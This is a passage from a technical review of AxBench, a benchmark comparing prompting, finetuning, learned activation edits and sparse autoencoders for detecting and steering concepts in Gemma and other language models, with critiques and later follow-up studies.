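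The paper's title claims that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Prompting does so by a large margin, but DiffMean's advantage depends on the layer. Its win rate against the SAE was 63.2% at layer 10 of the smaller model and 64.3% at layer 20 of the larger one, but only 55.2% and 52.2% at the two later layers. With 500 concepts, 52.2% is too close to an even split to count as a clear win. The SAE also did better than LAT, PCA, the linear probe and SSV, all of which had access to examples of the concept, so the table doesn't support a general claim that supervision beats SAEs.

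The paper's text gives win rates of 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for DiffMean, but its table gives 81.8% and 58.7%. The table's averages match the results for the four settings they summarise, so the table is the safer source, and the text's figures may be left over from an earlier draft. The methods rank in the same order either way.

### Why ReFT-r1 and SSV are so far apart

ReFT-r1 and SSV both train a single direction by making responses that contain the concept more probable. One came close to LoRA and the other finished last. They differ in how they set the amount of steering during training. SSV adds the same vector w everywhere, with no limit on its length. ReFT-r1 first uses its direction as a detector on each token of the training text,

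aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w)

and then steers by the average of the k largest detections:

Φ(hᵢ) = hᵢ + (mean of the k largest a) · w

If k is 2 and the detections on four tokens are 6, 4, 1 and 0, the edit adds 5w to every token. Training minimises the usual prediction loss plus a penalty on the detections outside the top k, here the 1. The direction must therefore respond strongly to a few tokens and weakly to the rest, and push the model towards the concept when added. After training, the experimenters replace the detected amount with a steering strength they choose, as they do for the other vectors.

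Wu and colleagues suggest that learning to detect and steer together may be the key to better methods. The gap between 0.543 and 0.026 is consistent with this, but the two methods differ in several ways. SSV's failure could also be related to its vector's unconstrained length, which makes a given steering factor mean something different for each concept. The comparison does show that training on the model's output is not enough by itself to produce a vector that steers well under this test.

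### Model size, layers and missing runs

The average score for prompting rose by half between Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, from 0.71 to 1.07, while the score for ReFT-r1 fell from 0.57 to 0.52. ReFT-r1 reached about 80% of the prompting score on the smaller model, and about 91% at layer 10, but 48% on the larger one. LoRA's score fell slightly, and LoReFT's rose from 0.71 to 0.77. The overall averages combine results from the smaller model, where the best methods scored nearly the same, with results from the larger one, where prompting scored much higher than the other methods.

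Prompting probably scored higher on the larger model because that model follows written instructions better. The learned edits' failure to benefit is harder to explain, since a more capable model should also be better at keeping steered text fluent. Two models, both from 2024, are too few to establish a trend. But if the gap keeps growing with model size, results on small models will make activation steering look more competitive than it would be on the models people use.

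Methods that edit activations at one layer scored much lower at the later of the two layers tested in each model. ReFT-r1 fell from 0.633 to 0.509 in the smaller model and from 0.630 to 0.401 in the larger one. DiffMean lost 40% of its score in the smaller model and half in the larger. The concept lists also differ between layers, but the position of the edit is a likelier cause of the drop than harder concepts. Prompting doesn't edit any layer, so its score can vary only with the concepts, the requests and chance. From the earlier layer's concepts to the later layer's, it went from 0.698 to 0.731 in the smaller model and from 1.075 to 1.072 in the larger one, so the later concepts were evidently no harder to elicit by prompting.

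AxBench tested only two layers per model, at roughly 40% and 75% of the model's depth or a little more. A vector method might do better at an untested layer. Averaging scores across the earlier and later layers also penalises a method that works well at only one of them, even though a practitioner would choose that layer. Using only the better layer in each model would raise DiffMean from 0.239 to 0.310 and ReFT-r1 from 0.543 to 0.632. That narrows the gap with prompting, but DiffMean still scores well below it.

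The two prompting scores on the smaller model differ by 0.033, which also helps in judging small gaps elsewhere. At layer 10, LoReFT scored 0.701 and prompting 0.698. This is the only setting where prompting didn't come first, and it is effectively a tie.

The average of 0.676 for full finetuning covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts. At the same two layers, 10 and 20, prompting averaged 0.71, LoReFT 0.71 and LoRA 0.64. With 20 concepts, changing one concept's score from 0 to 1 shifts a layer's score by 0.05, so the gap between full finetuning and prompting, 0.061 at layer 10 and 0.017 at layer 20, amounts to one or two concepts. Wu and colleagues say in their lay summary that full retraining came close behind prompting. This experiment doesn't show whether that would hold for the larger model, where prompting improved so much and LoRA did not.

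### What Wu and colleagues concluded

Wu and colleagues, in a paper published at ICML in July 2025, mainly conclude that prompting steers better than all existing methods, that finetuning comes second, and that SAEs are not competitive. Ranking finetuning second depends on counting LoReFT as finetuning, though it could equally be called an activation-editing method. The more useful distinction in these results is between edits trained on the model's output and directions read from its activations.

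AxBench also calls ReFT-r1 competitive on both tracks while offering interpretability that prompting lacks. For steering, "competitive" is fair on the smaller model but not on the larger one, where ReFT-r1 scored 0.630 and 0.401 against prompting's 1.075 and 1.072. Elsewhere the paper is more careful, stating that ReFT-r1 closes the gap to some extent and that steering through representations is not yet a dead end.

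Wu and colleagues' caveats mostly concern the SAE. Its concept descriptions come from automatic labelling, which tends to produce labels about particular words and miss more abstract concepts. The researchers accept that these labels partly explain the poor SAE scores, and expect that better labelling might raise them. They tried to allow for bad labels with the SAE-A variant, which picks a feature using the labelled examples. It averaged 0.157, slightly below the 0.165 of the original features, so this remedy didn't help.

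AxBench also acknowledges that supervised methods depend on a good generator of training examples, and it treats these methods and SAEs as complementary. To support its claim that supervised methods can cover as many concepts as an SAE, the paper releases trained dictionaries of ReFT-r1 and DiffMean vectors for about 16,000 concepts.

Christopher Potts, one of the benchmark's creators, returned to the argument in 2026 in his notes to *Methodological disaster zone*, a comic song about interpretability from Stanford. He objects that Anthropic's Golden Gate work did not compare its SAE with strong baselines such as simple prompting. He says that no method that works on internal representations beats prompting at the basic version of the task. He also estimates that the computation needed to train the Gemma Scope SAEs would cost between $210,000 and $350,000, not counting the cost of running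 Gemma to produce the activations. That figure covers the whole collection, across many layers and dictionary sizes, so it isn't directly comparable to the roughly $130 for one supervised dictionary. Even so, the difference is large enough that low cost is hardly an argument for SAEs when the concepts are already known.

Potts also defends having a benchmark at all. Interpretability researchers Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that the field is still working out its goals and should be free to explore without fixed metrics. Potts has some sympathy with this, but thinks that without benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do and unfashionable ideas struggle to get any. He concedes that fixed metrics can also keep people busy improving old ideas, but answers that tests like AxBench are cheap to replace. According to Stanford, the team built it in a few months on a very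 small budget. On that view, the ranking is one of many test results the field could produce, and a low score is as much a reason to build a better test as to abandon a method.

### Later entries on the leaderboard

Wu and colleagues keep a public leaderboard for the track, and three later entries somewhat modify the original conclusions. RePS, a 2025 training method from an overlapping team, averaged 0.720. It beat prompting at layer 10 of the smaller model, 0.756 to 0.698, but scored lower than prompting in the other three settings. On the larger model, it scored 0.892 and 0.624 at the two layers tested, much better than ReFT-r1, so ReFT-r1's low scores there did not reflect a general limit on learned steering.

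HyperSteer, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, trains a second network to generate steering vectors from written descriptions. It has the highest average on the leaderboard, 0.917 compared with 0.894 for prompting, but its average covers only layer 20 of each model. Prompting averaged 0.903 on those two settings, so HyperSteer's lead there is 0.014, which is smaller than the difference between prompting's own scores on two concept lists. HyperSteer therefore roughly matches prompting on this test, which no purely activation-based method in the original table did on the larger model.

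The remaining entry is an SAE whose features Arad and colleagues filtered by their effect on the model's output. It averaged 0.508 on the larger model, compared with 0.166 for the unfiltered SAE and 0.516 for ReFT-r1. Choosing different features from the same kind of SAE roughly tripled the score.

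## Why do good detectors of a concept often steer badly?

AxBench also scores most of the same methods on concept detection, which doesn't involve editing activations. A vector w that steers when added to activations can also detect a concept through its dot product with an activation h, h · w, so the same direction gets two scores. The methods do not rank in much the same order on both tracks, which suggests that the two scores don't both measure how well w captures the concept.

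### The detection track

Wu and colleagues test each detector on labelled texts, some with the concept and some without. The texts without it include hard negatives, which use a word associated with the concept in a different sense. For example, a detector for river banks should give a low score to a text about savings banks.

The labels apply to whole texts, but a direction gives one score per token, so Wu and colleagues have to pool the token scores. Their paper describes this step once as taking the maximum and once as taking the mean, and the instructions they publish with their code don't specify which is right. The choice can change which text ranks higher. If one text's tokens score 9, 1, 1 and 1 and another's score 4, 4, 4 and 4, the first text has the higher maximum and the second has the higher mean.

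The detection score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it. Suppose two texts with the concept score 9 and 4, and two without it score 5 and 1. Of the four pairs of one text with the concept and one without, only 4 against 5 is in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

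AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the experimenters don't need to choose a threshold. But a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when a concept is rare. At an AUROC of 0.942, about 6 in every 100 texts without the concept outscore a text with it, on average. Wu and colleagues therefore also provide a version of the test with 100 negative texts for each positive one.

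### Detection scores beside steering scores

Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard* gives AUROCs for the same four combinations of model and layer as the steering track. The table shows the average AUROCs beside the steering scores.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
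| SAE-A | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SSV | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |

Nine methods have both a detection score and a steering score, which makes 36 pairs. The better detector also steers better in 22 of them, and chance would give 18. The probe detects as well as DiffMean, but its steering score is less than half of DiffMean's. LAT and PCA are mediocre detectors, yet both steer slightly better than the probe.

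A bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text and not the language model's activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914, only 0.028 below DiffMean. Vocabulary alone is evidently enough to detect most of these concepts, even with the hard negatives. Any direction that picks up a concept's typical words could therefore get a high AUROC, whether or not the model uses that direction when it writes about the concept.

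SAE-A comes closest to a controlled comparison because only the choice of feature changes, while the steering method stays the same. It keeps the feature with the highest AUROC on the labelled training texts. This raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. One reason may be that many features activate when a concept is in the input without promoting it in the output, a distinction central to the work of Arad and colleagues.

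In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) found a similar gap with 17 concepts, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three other models or model versions. The main experiment compared 19 rules for pooling a passage's activations before computing a DiffMean vector. The best rule reached an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for using only the last token. Steering with the vectors hardly changed how much of the concept appeared in the output, even for rules that detected well. Agarwal attributes this to a fundamental limit of the representations, but the choice of layer may explain it instead. Agarwal picked each model's layer by detection accuracy, and for Llama-3.1-8B this was the last of 32 layers, so no later layer could process the edit.

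### Why the best classifier isn't the best vector to add

Neuroscientists encountered this problem earlier. *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with two sensors. One records a brain signal plus noise, and the other records only the same noise. Subtracting the second recording from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so a good classifier gives the second sensor a large weight even though it records no signal. The weights show how to extract the signal, not how the signal changes the recordings. Steering requires knowing how a concept changes activations, because the aim is to change them in the same way.

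The same thing can happen with activations of two numbers. Suppose texts without the concept average (0, 0) and texts with it average (1, 0), so the mean difference is (1, 0) and the second coordinate carries no information about the concept by itself. Within each group, both coordinates vary normally with variance 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.8. The best linear classifier then points along

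w = Σ⁻¹ (1, 0), where Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]

which is proportional to (1, −0.8), or (0.78, −0.62) at length one. The negative weight is useful because a high second coordinate suggests that noise has pushed up both numbers, and the classifier corrects for this.

A direction's d′ measures how well it detects the concept. It is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores within a group. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean difference has d′ = 1 and an AUROC of 0.76, while the classifier has d′ = 1.67 and an AUROC of 0.88.

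The classifier does worse as a steering vector. Using it to raise the first coordinate by 1, as the concept does, means adding (1, −0.8), which also lowers the second by 0.8. The two coordinates normally rise and fall together, and the gap between them has a standard deviation of only 0.63. The classifier's edit changes this gap by 1.8, or 2.8 standard deviations, while adding the mean difference changes it by 1, or 1.6 standard deviations. The classifier's edit therefore moves the activation further from what the later layers usually receive.

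Haufe and colleagues also correct the classifier's weights by multiplying them by the covariance of the data. Here Σ(1, −0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along the mean difference again. A researcher could apply this correction to a trained probe before steering with it.

In this example the classifier detects better than the mean difference, whereas on AxBench's real data the probe and DiffMean tie at detection. But directions that tie can still differ. In the example, (0.53, −0.85) has the same AUROC as the mean difference, 0.76, although adding it moves the irrelevant coordinate more than the relevant one. Activations with thousands of dimensions allow many such ties. Correlated noise is therefore a plausible reason for the probe's poor steering, and steering with corrected probes on AxBench's concepts would test it.

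### Good detectors that steer backwards

Some directions detect a concept well but suppress it when added to a model's activations. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports this for DiffMean vectors computed from the outputs of individual attention heads. The paper covers five concepts, including truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking, and three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. In Qwen, one vector for wealth-seeking had an AUROC of 0.97, yet the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as the steering strength rose.

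They found inverted vectors for all 15 combinations of model and concept. For each combination, they selected the three strongest inverted vectors and the three strongest normal ones on one set of questions, then measured them again on another set. This shows that inverted vectors exist across these models and concepts, but not how common they are.

Inverted vectors are a problem for inference-time intervention (ITI), a popular method that steers several attention heads at once and chooses the heads that best detect the concept. Any inverted vectors work against the rest. Without steering, 71% of Gemma's answers were truthful. With ITI, the share stayed at 71% when the aim was to raise truthfulness, and rose to 75% when the aim was to lower it.

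To find the inverted vectors without generating text, Torop and colleagues steered one head while the model processed a question. They then checked whether later heads that also detect the concept moved towards it or away from it. The sign of the average movement correctly classified 81% of the 90 selected vectors. Reversing the vectors that moved later heads away from the concept improved ITI in 27 of 30 experiments, and all three exceptions were in Qwen. After this change, steering Gemma towards truthfulness raised it to 82%, and steering away lowered it to 65%. Torop and colleagues treat the movement of later heads as a symptom of inversion rather than its explanation, so it remains unclear why these vectors work backwards.

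### Training one direction for both tasks

ReFT-r1 avoids choosing a direction by detection alone. With the detections aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ · w) and the edit Φ, which adds w times the average of the k largest detections, its training objective is

minimise −Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x; Φ) + λ Σ aᵢ, with the second sum over tokens outside the top k

where λ sets how much the penalty on scattered detections counts.

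If m is the average activation of the k tokens with the largest detections, the edit adds (m · w)w, so w sets both the size of the edit and its direction. Because ReLU makes every detection zero or positive, the edit always pushes along +w. An inverted vector would do badly on this objective because the more strongly it detected the concept, the more it would suppress the response that training is meant to encourage. DiffMean and the probe have no similar safeguard against inverted vectors.

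ReFT-r1 uses one direction to do both tasks fairly well, scoring 0.938 on detection and 0.543 on steering, so the two don't inherently conflict. But this doesn't show that learning to detect improves steering. LoReFT, which also trains on the model's output but has no detection term, steers better, at 0.741. SSV has no detection term either and still scores 0.912 on detection, so a direction trained only to change the output can become a good detector. Training ReFT-r1 with a fixed amount of steering, instead of an amount set by detection, would show how much the joint objective contributes.

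### Can geometry predict which vectors will steer?

Several papers from 2026 examine whether researchers can predict whether a vector will steer a model, and some seem at first to contradict AxBench. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) applied DiffMean steering to 36 datasets of questions about model behaviour. Steering tended to work better on datasets with a higher d′ along the DiffMean direction, and it backfired on fewer of their examples.

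Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to 38 datasets and six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They measured steerability on multiple-choice questions, as the slope at which the model's preference for the desired answer rises with steering strength. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

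where μ is the DiffMean vector and the traces add up the variances of all coordinates in each group. Across datasets, layers and models, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, which corresponds to about 58% of the variance. The correlation was still 0.74 after they removed differences between datasets.

If the vectors kept their natural lengths, part of this correlation could come from the length of μ, because a longer μ raises the SNR and also moves activations further at each strength. But another predictor, the average cosine between μ and the differences within individual pairs of examples, doesn't depend on the length of μ and did nearly as well. The researchers also built artificial activations with a known concept direction. In these, the SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely μ matched the true direction, which suggests that DiffMean steers well when the examples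 are clean enough to recover that direction.

These results are compatible with AxBench because they compare concepts and layers under one method, whereas AxBench compares methods on the same concepts. In the two-number example, moving the groups further apart helps DiffMean at detection and presumably at steering, while switching from DiffMean to the classifier helps detection only. The SNR also ignores correlations between coordinates, so it leaves out the kind of separation that doesn't help steering. In the example, it is 1/(2 + 2) = 0.25 whether the noise correlation is 0 or 0.8, although the best AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.88. Bhattarai and Alhanai caution that their evidence is correlational and that they didn't test fluency in free text.

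*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses the model's own readout to predict steering. It applies the model's final output step directly to a middle layer's activations and measures whether this picks out the concept's token. This test is stricter than detection by a separately trained probe, which can use information that the output step would ignore. Across 24 families of concepts, DiffMean raised the probability of the target token most where this readout worked well. Readout scores from Gemma also predicted steering in Qwen-7B and Llama-8B, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.88, so the measure may capture which concepts are easy for language models in general rather than anything specific to one model's geometry. The paper also judges steering by the probability of a single token, which makes success easier to define than in an AxBench answer.

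Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, tried to predict how SAE features steer from their decoder directions alone, without running the model. For features related to refusal, they recorded the smallest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Their main predictor was neighbour density, the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours. At layer 20, features with higher neighbour density tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.29 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the correlation was close to zero.

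Khan and colleagues attribute this to overlap between directions. If two unit-length directions have a cosine of 0.6, adding 5 units of one also moves the activation 3 units along the other. When the neighbours promote refusal too, their effects add up. The same overlap could make crowded features less precise, since a neighbour may promote something else. The study didn't measure side effects, however.

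The predictor still has only modest practical value. It ranks features but explains almost none of the variation in the steering strength required, partly because the experimenters tried only eight positive strengths. At layer 20 of the smaller model, 87 of the 88 features that reached the target did so at a strength of 2, 3 or 5. The keyword classifier used to count refusals detected only 57.5% of them. Before measuring anything, Khan and colleagues had discarded features with little effect on the model's output, so the method mostly ranks features that had already passed a causal test.

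Decoder geometry can't show whether a feature has the same effect in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the consistency of feature effects at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B by removing each feature in many contexts and recording how the scores of possible next tokens changed. Few features shifted the scores in a consistent direction across contexts.

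Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions, while features involved in copying or rule-following mostly had scattered effects. This makes sense for copying, because a feature can reliably detect that a pattern is repeating, but the token it helps the model produce depends on what followed the pattern last time, so there is no fixed output to steer towards. Hoang and colleagues removed active features, which is not quite the same as adding absent ones, but their results suggest that some features are good detectors and matter to the model's predictions without providing a usable steering vector.

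## Were sparse autoencoders given a fair test?

The SAE's average score of 0.165 on AxBench depends partly on how Wu and colleagues tested it. For each concept, they steered with a single feature, chosen because its automatic label named the concept. On the smaller model, they used SAEs trained on a different version of the model from the one they steered. Critics have objected to these choices and to how the team set the steering strength. Any of these could have given a good SAE a low score, and later experiments give some idea of how much each mattered.

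### SAEs from a different version of the model

Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, which has had further training in answering requests. No SAEs for that version existed at the time, so they used SAEs trained on the base model, which only continues text. For Gemma-2-9B, they had SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model.

This mismatch explains little of the SAEs' low scores. The SAEs averaged 0.164 on the smaller model and 0.166 on the larger one, where they matched the model under test. Other differences between the models could hide an effect, so it helps to compare the SAEs with DiffMean, whose vectors always came from the model under test. DiffMean's lead over the SAEs barely changed between models. At the earlier layer, it scored 1.7 times as high as the SAE in both. At the later layer, it scored 1.2 times as high in the smaller model and 1.1 times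 as high in the larger one.

### Labels that misdescribe features

GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the Neuronpedia labels that served as AxBench's concepts. A feature with a wrong label scores 0 even when it steers the model cleanly towards something else.

*A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) shows that a feature's label can be a poor guide to its effect when steering. Xie ran instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B on prompts with and without a formatting instruction and looked for features that were among the most active only when the instruction was present. For the instruction to answer in JSON, a data format, three of these features had labels related to JSON. Steering with each of them, without the instruction, produced valid JSON in 44%, 26% and 0% of answers. For answers in capital letters, the best feature had a label about rules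 and conditions in user agreements, so a search of the labels for "uppercase" would have missed it. Steering with this feature worked 82% of the time, compared with 70% for simply asking the model to use capitals.

A feature can also score 0 when its label is nearly right. Jørgensen and Hansen steered with a feature that they had matched to "cavalry". Given a request about an ambiguous sentence, "The chicken is ready to eat", the model began writing about a hungry horse. The judge gave this a concept rating of 0, so the overall score was also 0.

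The SAE-A variant chose features by how well they detect a concept instead of by their labels, and it steered no better. Bad labels could still have hurt the original results, because SAE-A may have replaced badly labelled features with ones that detect the concept well but steer badly.

### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues propose two scores to separate features that respond to a concept from features that produce it. Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most under the logit lens.

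The input score measures whether the feature also responds to these tokens. The researchers collect between 20 and 100 texts that strongly activate the feature and note the token in each text where it is most active. The score is

input score = (peak tokens that are on the list) / (all peak tokens)

A feature with 37 of 45 peak tokens on its list would score 0.82.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. They then find the listed token that the model now ranks highest as the next token. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

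P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P(with the feature amplified) − P(without)

Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the factor (1 − r/V) is almost 1 for any token ranked near the top. The listed tokens are also very unlikely to follow the neutral opening without steering. The output score is therefore roughly the probability of one of the feature's own tokens when the feature is amplified. Computing the score takes about six seconds per feature on one graphics processor and needs no labelled examples.

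A feature can have a high input score and a low output score, or the reverse. One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Steering strongly with it after the words "She saw a" made the model repeat "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it made the model write about a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

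Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of both Gemma models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The last third showed the reverse pattern, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few features scored high on both. Those that did often made the model produce words that commonly follow the listed ones. For example, a feature with "contact" at the top of its list made the model write "lenses". These results help explain why SAE-A failed, since the best detector will often be an input feature.

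They then steered with the sampled features after 50 neutral openings and counted how many listed tokens appeared in the next 20. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, but 1.1 to 1.4 for features with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. Some of this improvement comes from using the same list of tokens for both the output score and the count. AxBench is a more independent test because its judge doesn't use the list.

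### How much of the gain came from the filter?

For that test, Arad and colleagues used AxBench's pairs of concepts and features for Gemma-2-9B and discarded features with low output scores. The table shows the average score of the remaining features.

| SAE features included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, new implementation | 0.293 | 0.387 |
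| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| Output score at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

About half of the threefold gain over the original result came from the new implementation, before any filtering. At layer 31, the implementation added 0.247 and the filter added 0.083. At layer 20, the implementation added 0.102 and the filter added 0.253. The filter may help more at layer 20 because few features that early in the model have high output scores. Averaged over both layers, filtering raised the score from 0.340 to 0.508, an improvement of about 50%.

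Arad and colleagues suggest that the rest of the gain may come from different requests or an unstable judge. They matched requests to the type of concept, such as a mathematical problem for a mathematical concept, and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. They also combined the ratings differently, which may matter more. AxBench scores each answer and then averages the scores, whereas Arad and colleagues averaged each rating over a concept's five answers and then took the harmonic mean.

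If five answers are all fluent and on topic but only one contains the concept, and does so perfectly, AxBench's rule gives 0.4, while the other rule gives 3 / (1/0.4 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 0.86. The second rule never scores a method lower than AxBench's does, and it can score a method much higher if that method works only occasionally, as the SAEs do.

A check by Jørgensen and Hansen also points to the scoring. They steered with 100 random features, kept each feature's original Neuronpedia label, and combined the ratings as AxBench does. The results were largely consistent with AxBench's published results, so ordinary SAE features don't seem to steer much better than AxBench reported.

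A bigger problem is that the SAE and the other methods were scored on different sets of concepts. Each feature in the test belongs to one concept, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. Arad and colleagues compared the SAE's average on the remaining concepts with AxBench's published averages for the other methods on all 500. They didn't re-run those methods on the smaller set, and they don't report how many concepts it contained.

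The averages put a lower limit on how many concepts the strictest filter removed. If the filtered and unfiltered averages come from the same answers, the remaining concepts can't have a higher total score than all the concepts together. At layer 20, at most 54% of the concepts (0.293 / 0.546) can therefore remain, so the filter removed at least 46%. At layer 31, it removed at least 18%.

The remaining concepts are probably easier for every method, because their features promote recognisable words. At layer 31, the SAE's filtered features scored 0.470 on these concepts, while ReFT-r1 scored 0.401 on the full list, so it is too early to say that the SAE beat ReFT-r1. Arad and colleagues say that at layer 20 the SAE reached 90.7% of the best comparable method's score. That percentage matches a comparison with LoRA, which scored 0.602. ReFT-r1 scored 0.630, and the SAE reached only 87% of that.

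### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags that Stack Exchange users had given their own posts. They used 11 forums, on subjects from cooking to physics, and looked for SAE features that were active in posts with a particular tag.

For each post, they calculated the share of tokens on which a feature was active. If this share was above a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag, and they tried thresholds from 5% to 95%. They scored each match with a version of F1, a standard measure that combines precision and recall:

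F1 = 2TP / (2TP + c · FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts where the feature correctly predicts the tag, FP is the number of false alarms and FN is the number of tagged posts it misses. The weight c adjusts for how common the tag is, so that scores for rare and common tags are comparable. With their settings, c is about 10 for a tag that appears on 1% of posts, so a false alarm counts ten times as much as a miss. They justify this heavy penalty by noting that a secondary topic in a post often has no tag. A low penalty would favour features that respond to passing mentions.

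They excluded tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They tested these at layers 17 and 32 of instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 features. To guard against overfitting, they tuned the procedure only on layer 32 and seven of the forums.

On several forums, the chosen features scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench, where LoRA got 0.602 and 0.580 on this model. The features still scored below prompting overall, but the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone, so the overall difference must come largely from fluency and relevance to the request.

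Prompting also scored higher with the new labels than with the random Neuronpedia ones. Jørgensen and Hansen think this may be because the model understands simpler labels better. A tag such as "baseball" is easier to work into an answer than "terms related to programming errors and error handling", a Neuronpedia label in AxBench. LoRA would probably have benefited too, but they didn't train it on the new concepts, so their result shows that SAEs can score well on AxBench's scale but not that SAEs steer as well as LoRA.

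It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from better labels. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave the chosen features their old Neuronpedia labels, the features still steered better than random ones. At least some of the gain must come from choosing different features, though features that match a single tag cleanly may also be easier to label automatically. Removing the output-score requirement made only a modest difference. Features active almost exclusively on one topic often steered well towards it, even without a test of their effect on the output.

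This study also answers the objection that AxBench used SAEs with relatively many active features per token. AxBench used them because they were the ones Neuronpedia had labelled, but Jørgensen and Hansen found that much sparser SAEs made little difference to steering. The method may not carry over to other models, however, because the pair couldn't get good results from Llama-3.1-8B with a different collection of SAEs.

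### Did AxBench use one strength for every feature?

Wu and colleagues state that in AxBench they selected the steering factor independently for every concept. They also multiplied it by the feature's own maximum activation, and they plot the distribution of the chosen factors, which would make no sense with a single value. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore appear to have misread the paper when they write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features. A single strength would have been a serious handicap, since features differ in how much steering they need.

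AxBench still chose steering strengths less reliably than its critics did. Wu and colleagues compared 14 factors using five answers at each, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen compared 20 strengths for each feature. They generated 20 answers at every strength and repeatedly split them, using 15 to choose the strength and the other five to score it. With only five answers, most of which score 0, a feature that works only occasionally may end up with a poor setting. But the 100 random features scored about as badly with the more careful procedure, so strength selection is unlikely to be the main reason for AxBench's low SAE scores.

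### Starting with a concept or with a feature

The higher scores mostly come from feature-first evaluations, in which researchers start with the SAE's features, look for ones that steer well, and then work out what concept each one represents. They drop features without a clear effect. In a concept-first evaluation, researchers choose a concept in advance and test whether the method can steer towards it, so it counts as a failure if the SAE has no suitable feature.

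AxBench took its concepts from feature labels but scored SAEs on every concept, so it is a concept-first test. The selected results of Arad and colleagues and of Jørgensen and Hansen are feature-first. This difference would also explain why labelled text helped Jørgensen and Hansen so much more than it helped SAE-A. SAE-A had to use a feature for each of 500 concepts, however poor the best match was, while Jørgensen and Hansen could choose the 50 best matches from a huge number of possible pairs. The two methods differ in other ways too, but both results make sense if an SAE has some features that steer very well but lacks an effective feature for many of the concepts a user might name.

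Whether the output-score filter helps can depend on how the evaluation scores the concepts that the filter removes. If a user asks for all 500 concepts and the removed ones count as 0 because they get no steering, filtering can't raise the average over the full list. The filter helps this user only if it leads to a better feature for the same concept.

Arad and colleagues do describe this use. For the concept "apple", an experimenter would amplify several candidate features and keep one with a high output score. Their AxBench test couldn't show whether this works, because it had only one feature per concept. A more direct test would be to take the ten features that best detect each concept, choose the one with the highest output score, and report the result for all 500 concepts.

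Each kind of evaluation supports a different use. A developer who wants a model to discuss a particular topic needs concept-first results, and the single-feature results give little reason to choose an SAE. A researcher exploring what a model represents can start with whatever features the SAE provides. For this, Jørgensen and Hansen's results are encouraging because they show that some features have the effects expected from their labels, though they provide little evidence about the features that were left out.

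In their survey, Lamsiyah and colleagues similarly recommend trying direct activation directions to control a model's output before turning to an SAE and searching for features. They find SAEs more compelling when a reusable set of features helps with discovery or with many different questions. They also propose testing several SAEs with the same selection rules, to separate the quality of an SAE from the quality of the search.

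### One feature or many?

AxBench allowed the SAE only one feature per concept, but SAEs often split a concept into several similar features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, study methods that combine many features into one steering vector. These methods run the SAE on examples with and without the desired behaviour, rank features by how differently they respond, and keep the highest-ranked ones. The vector is

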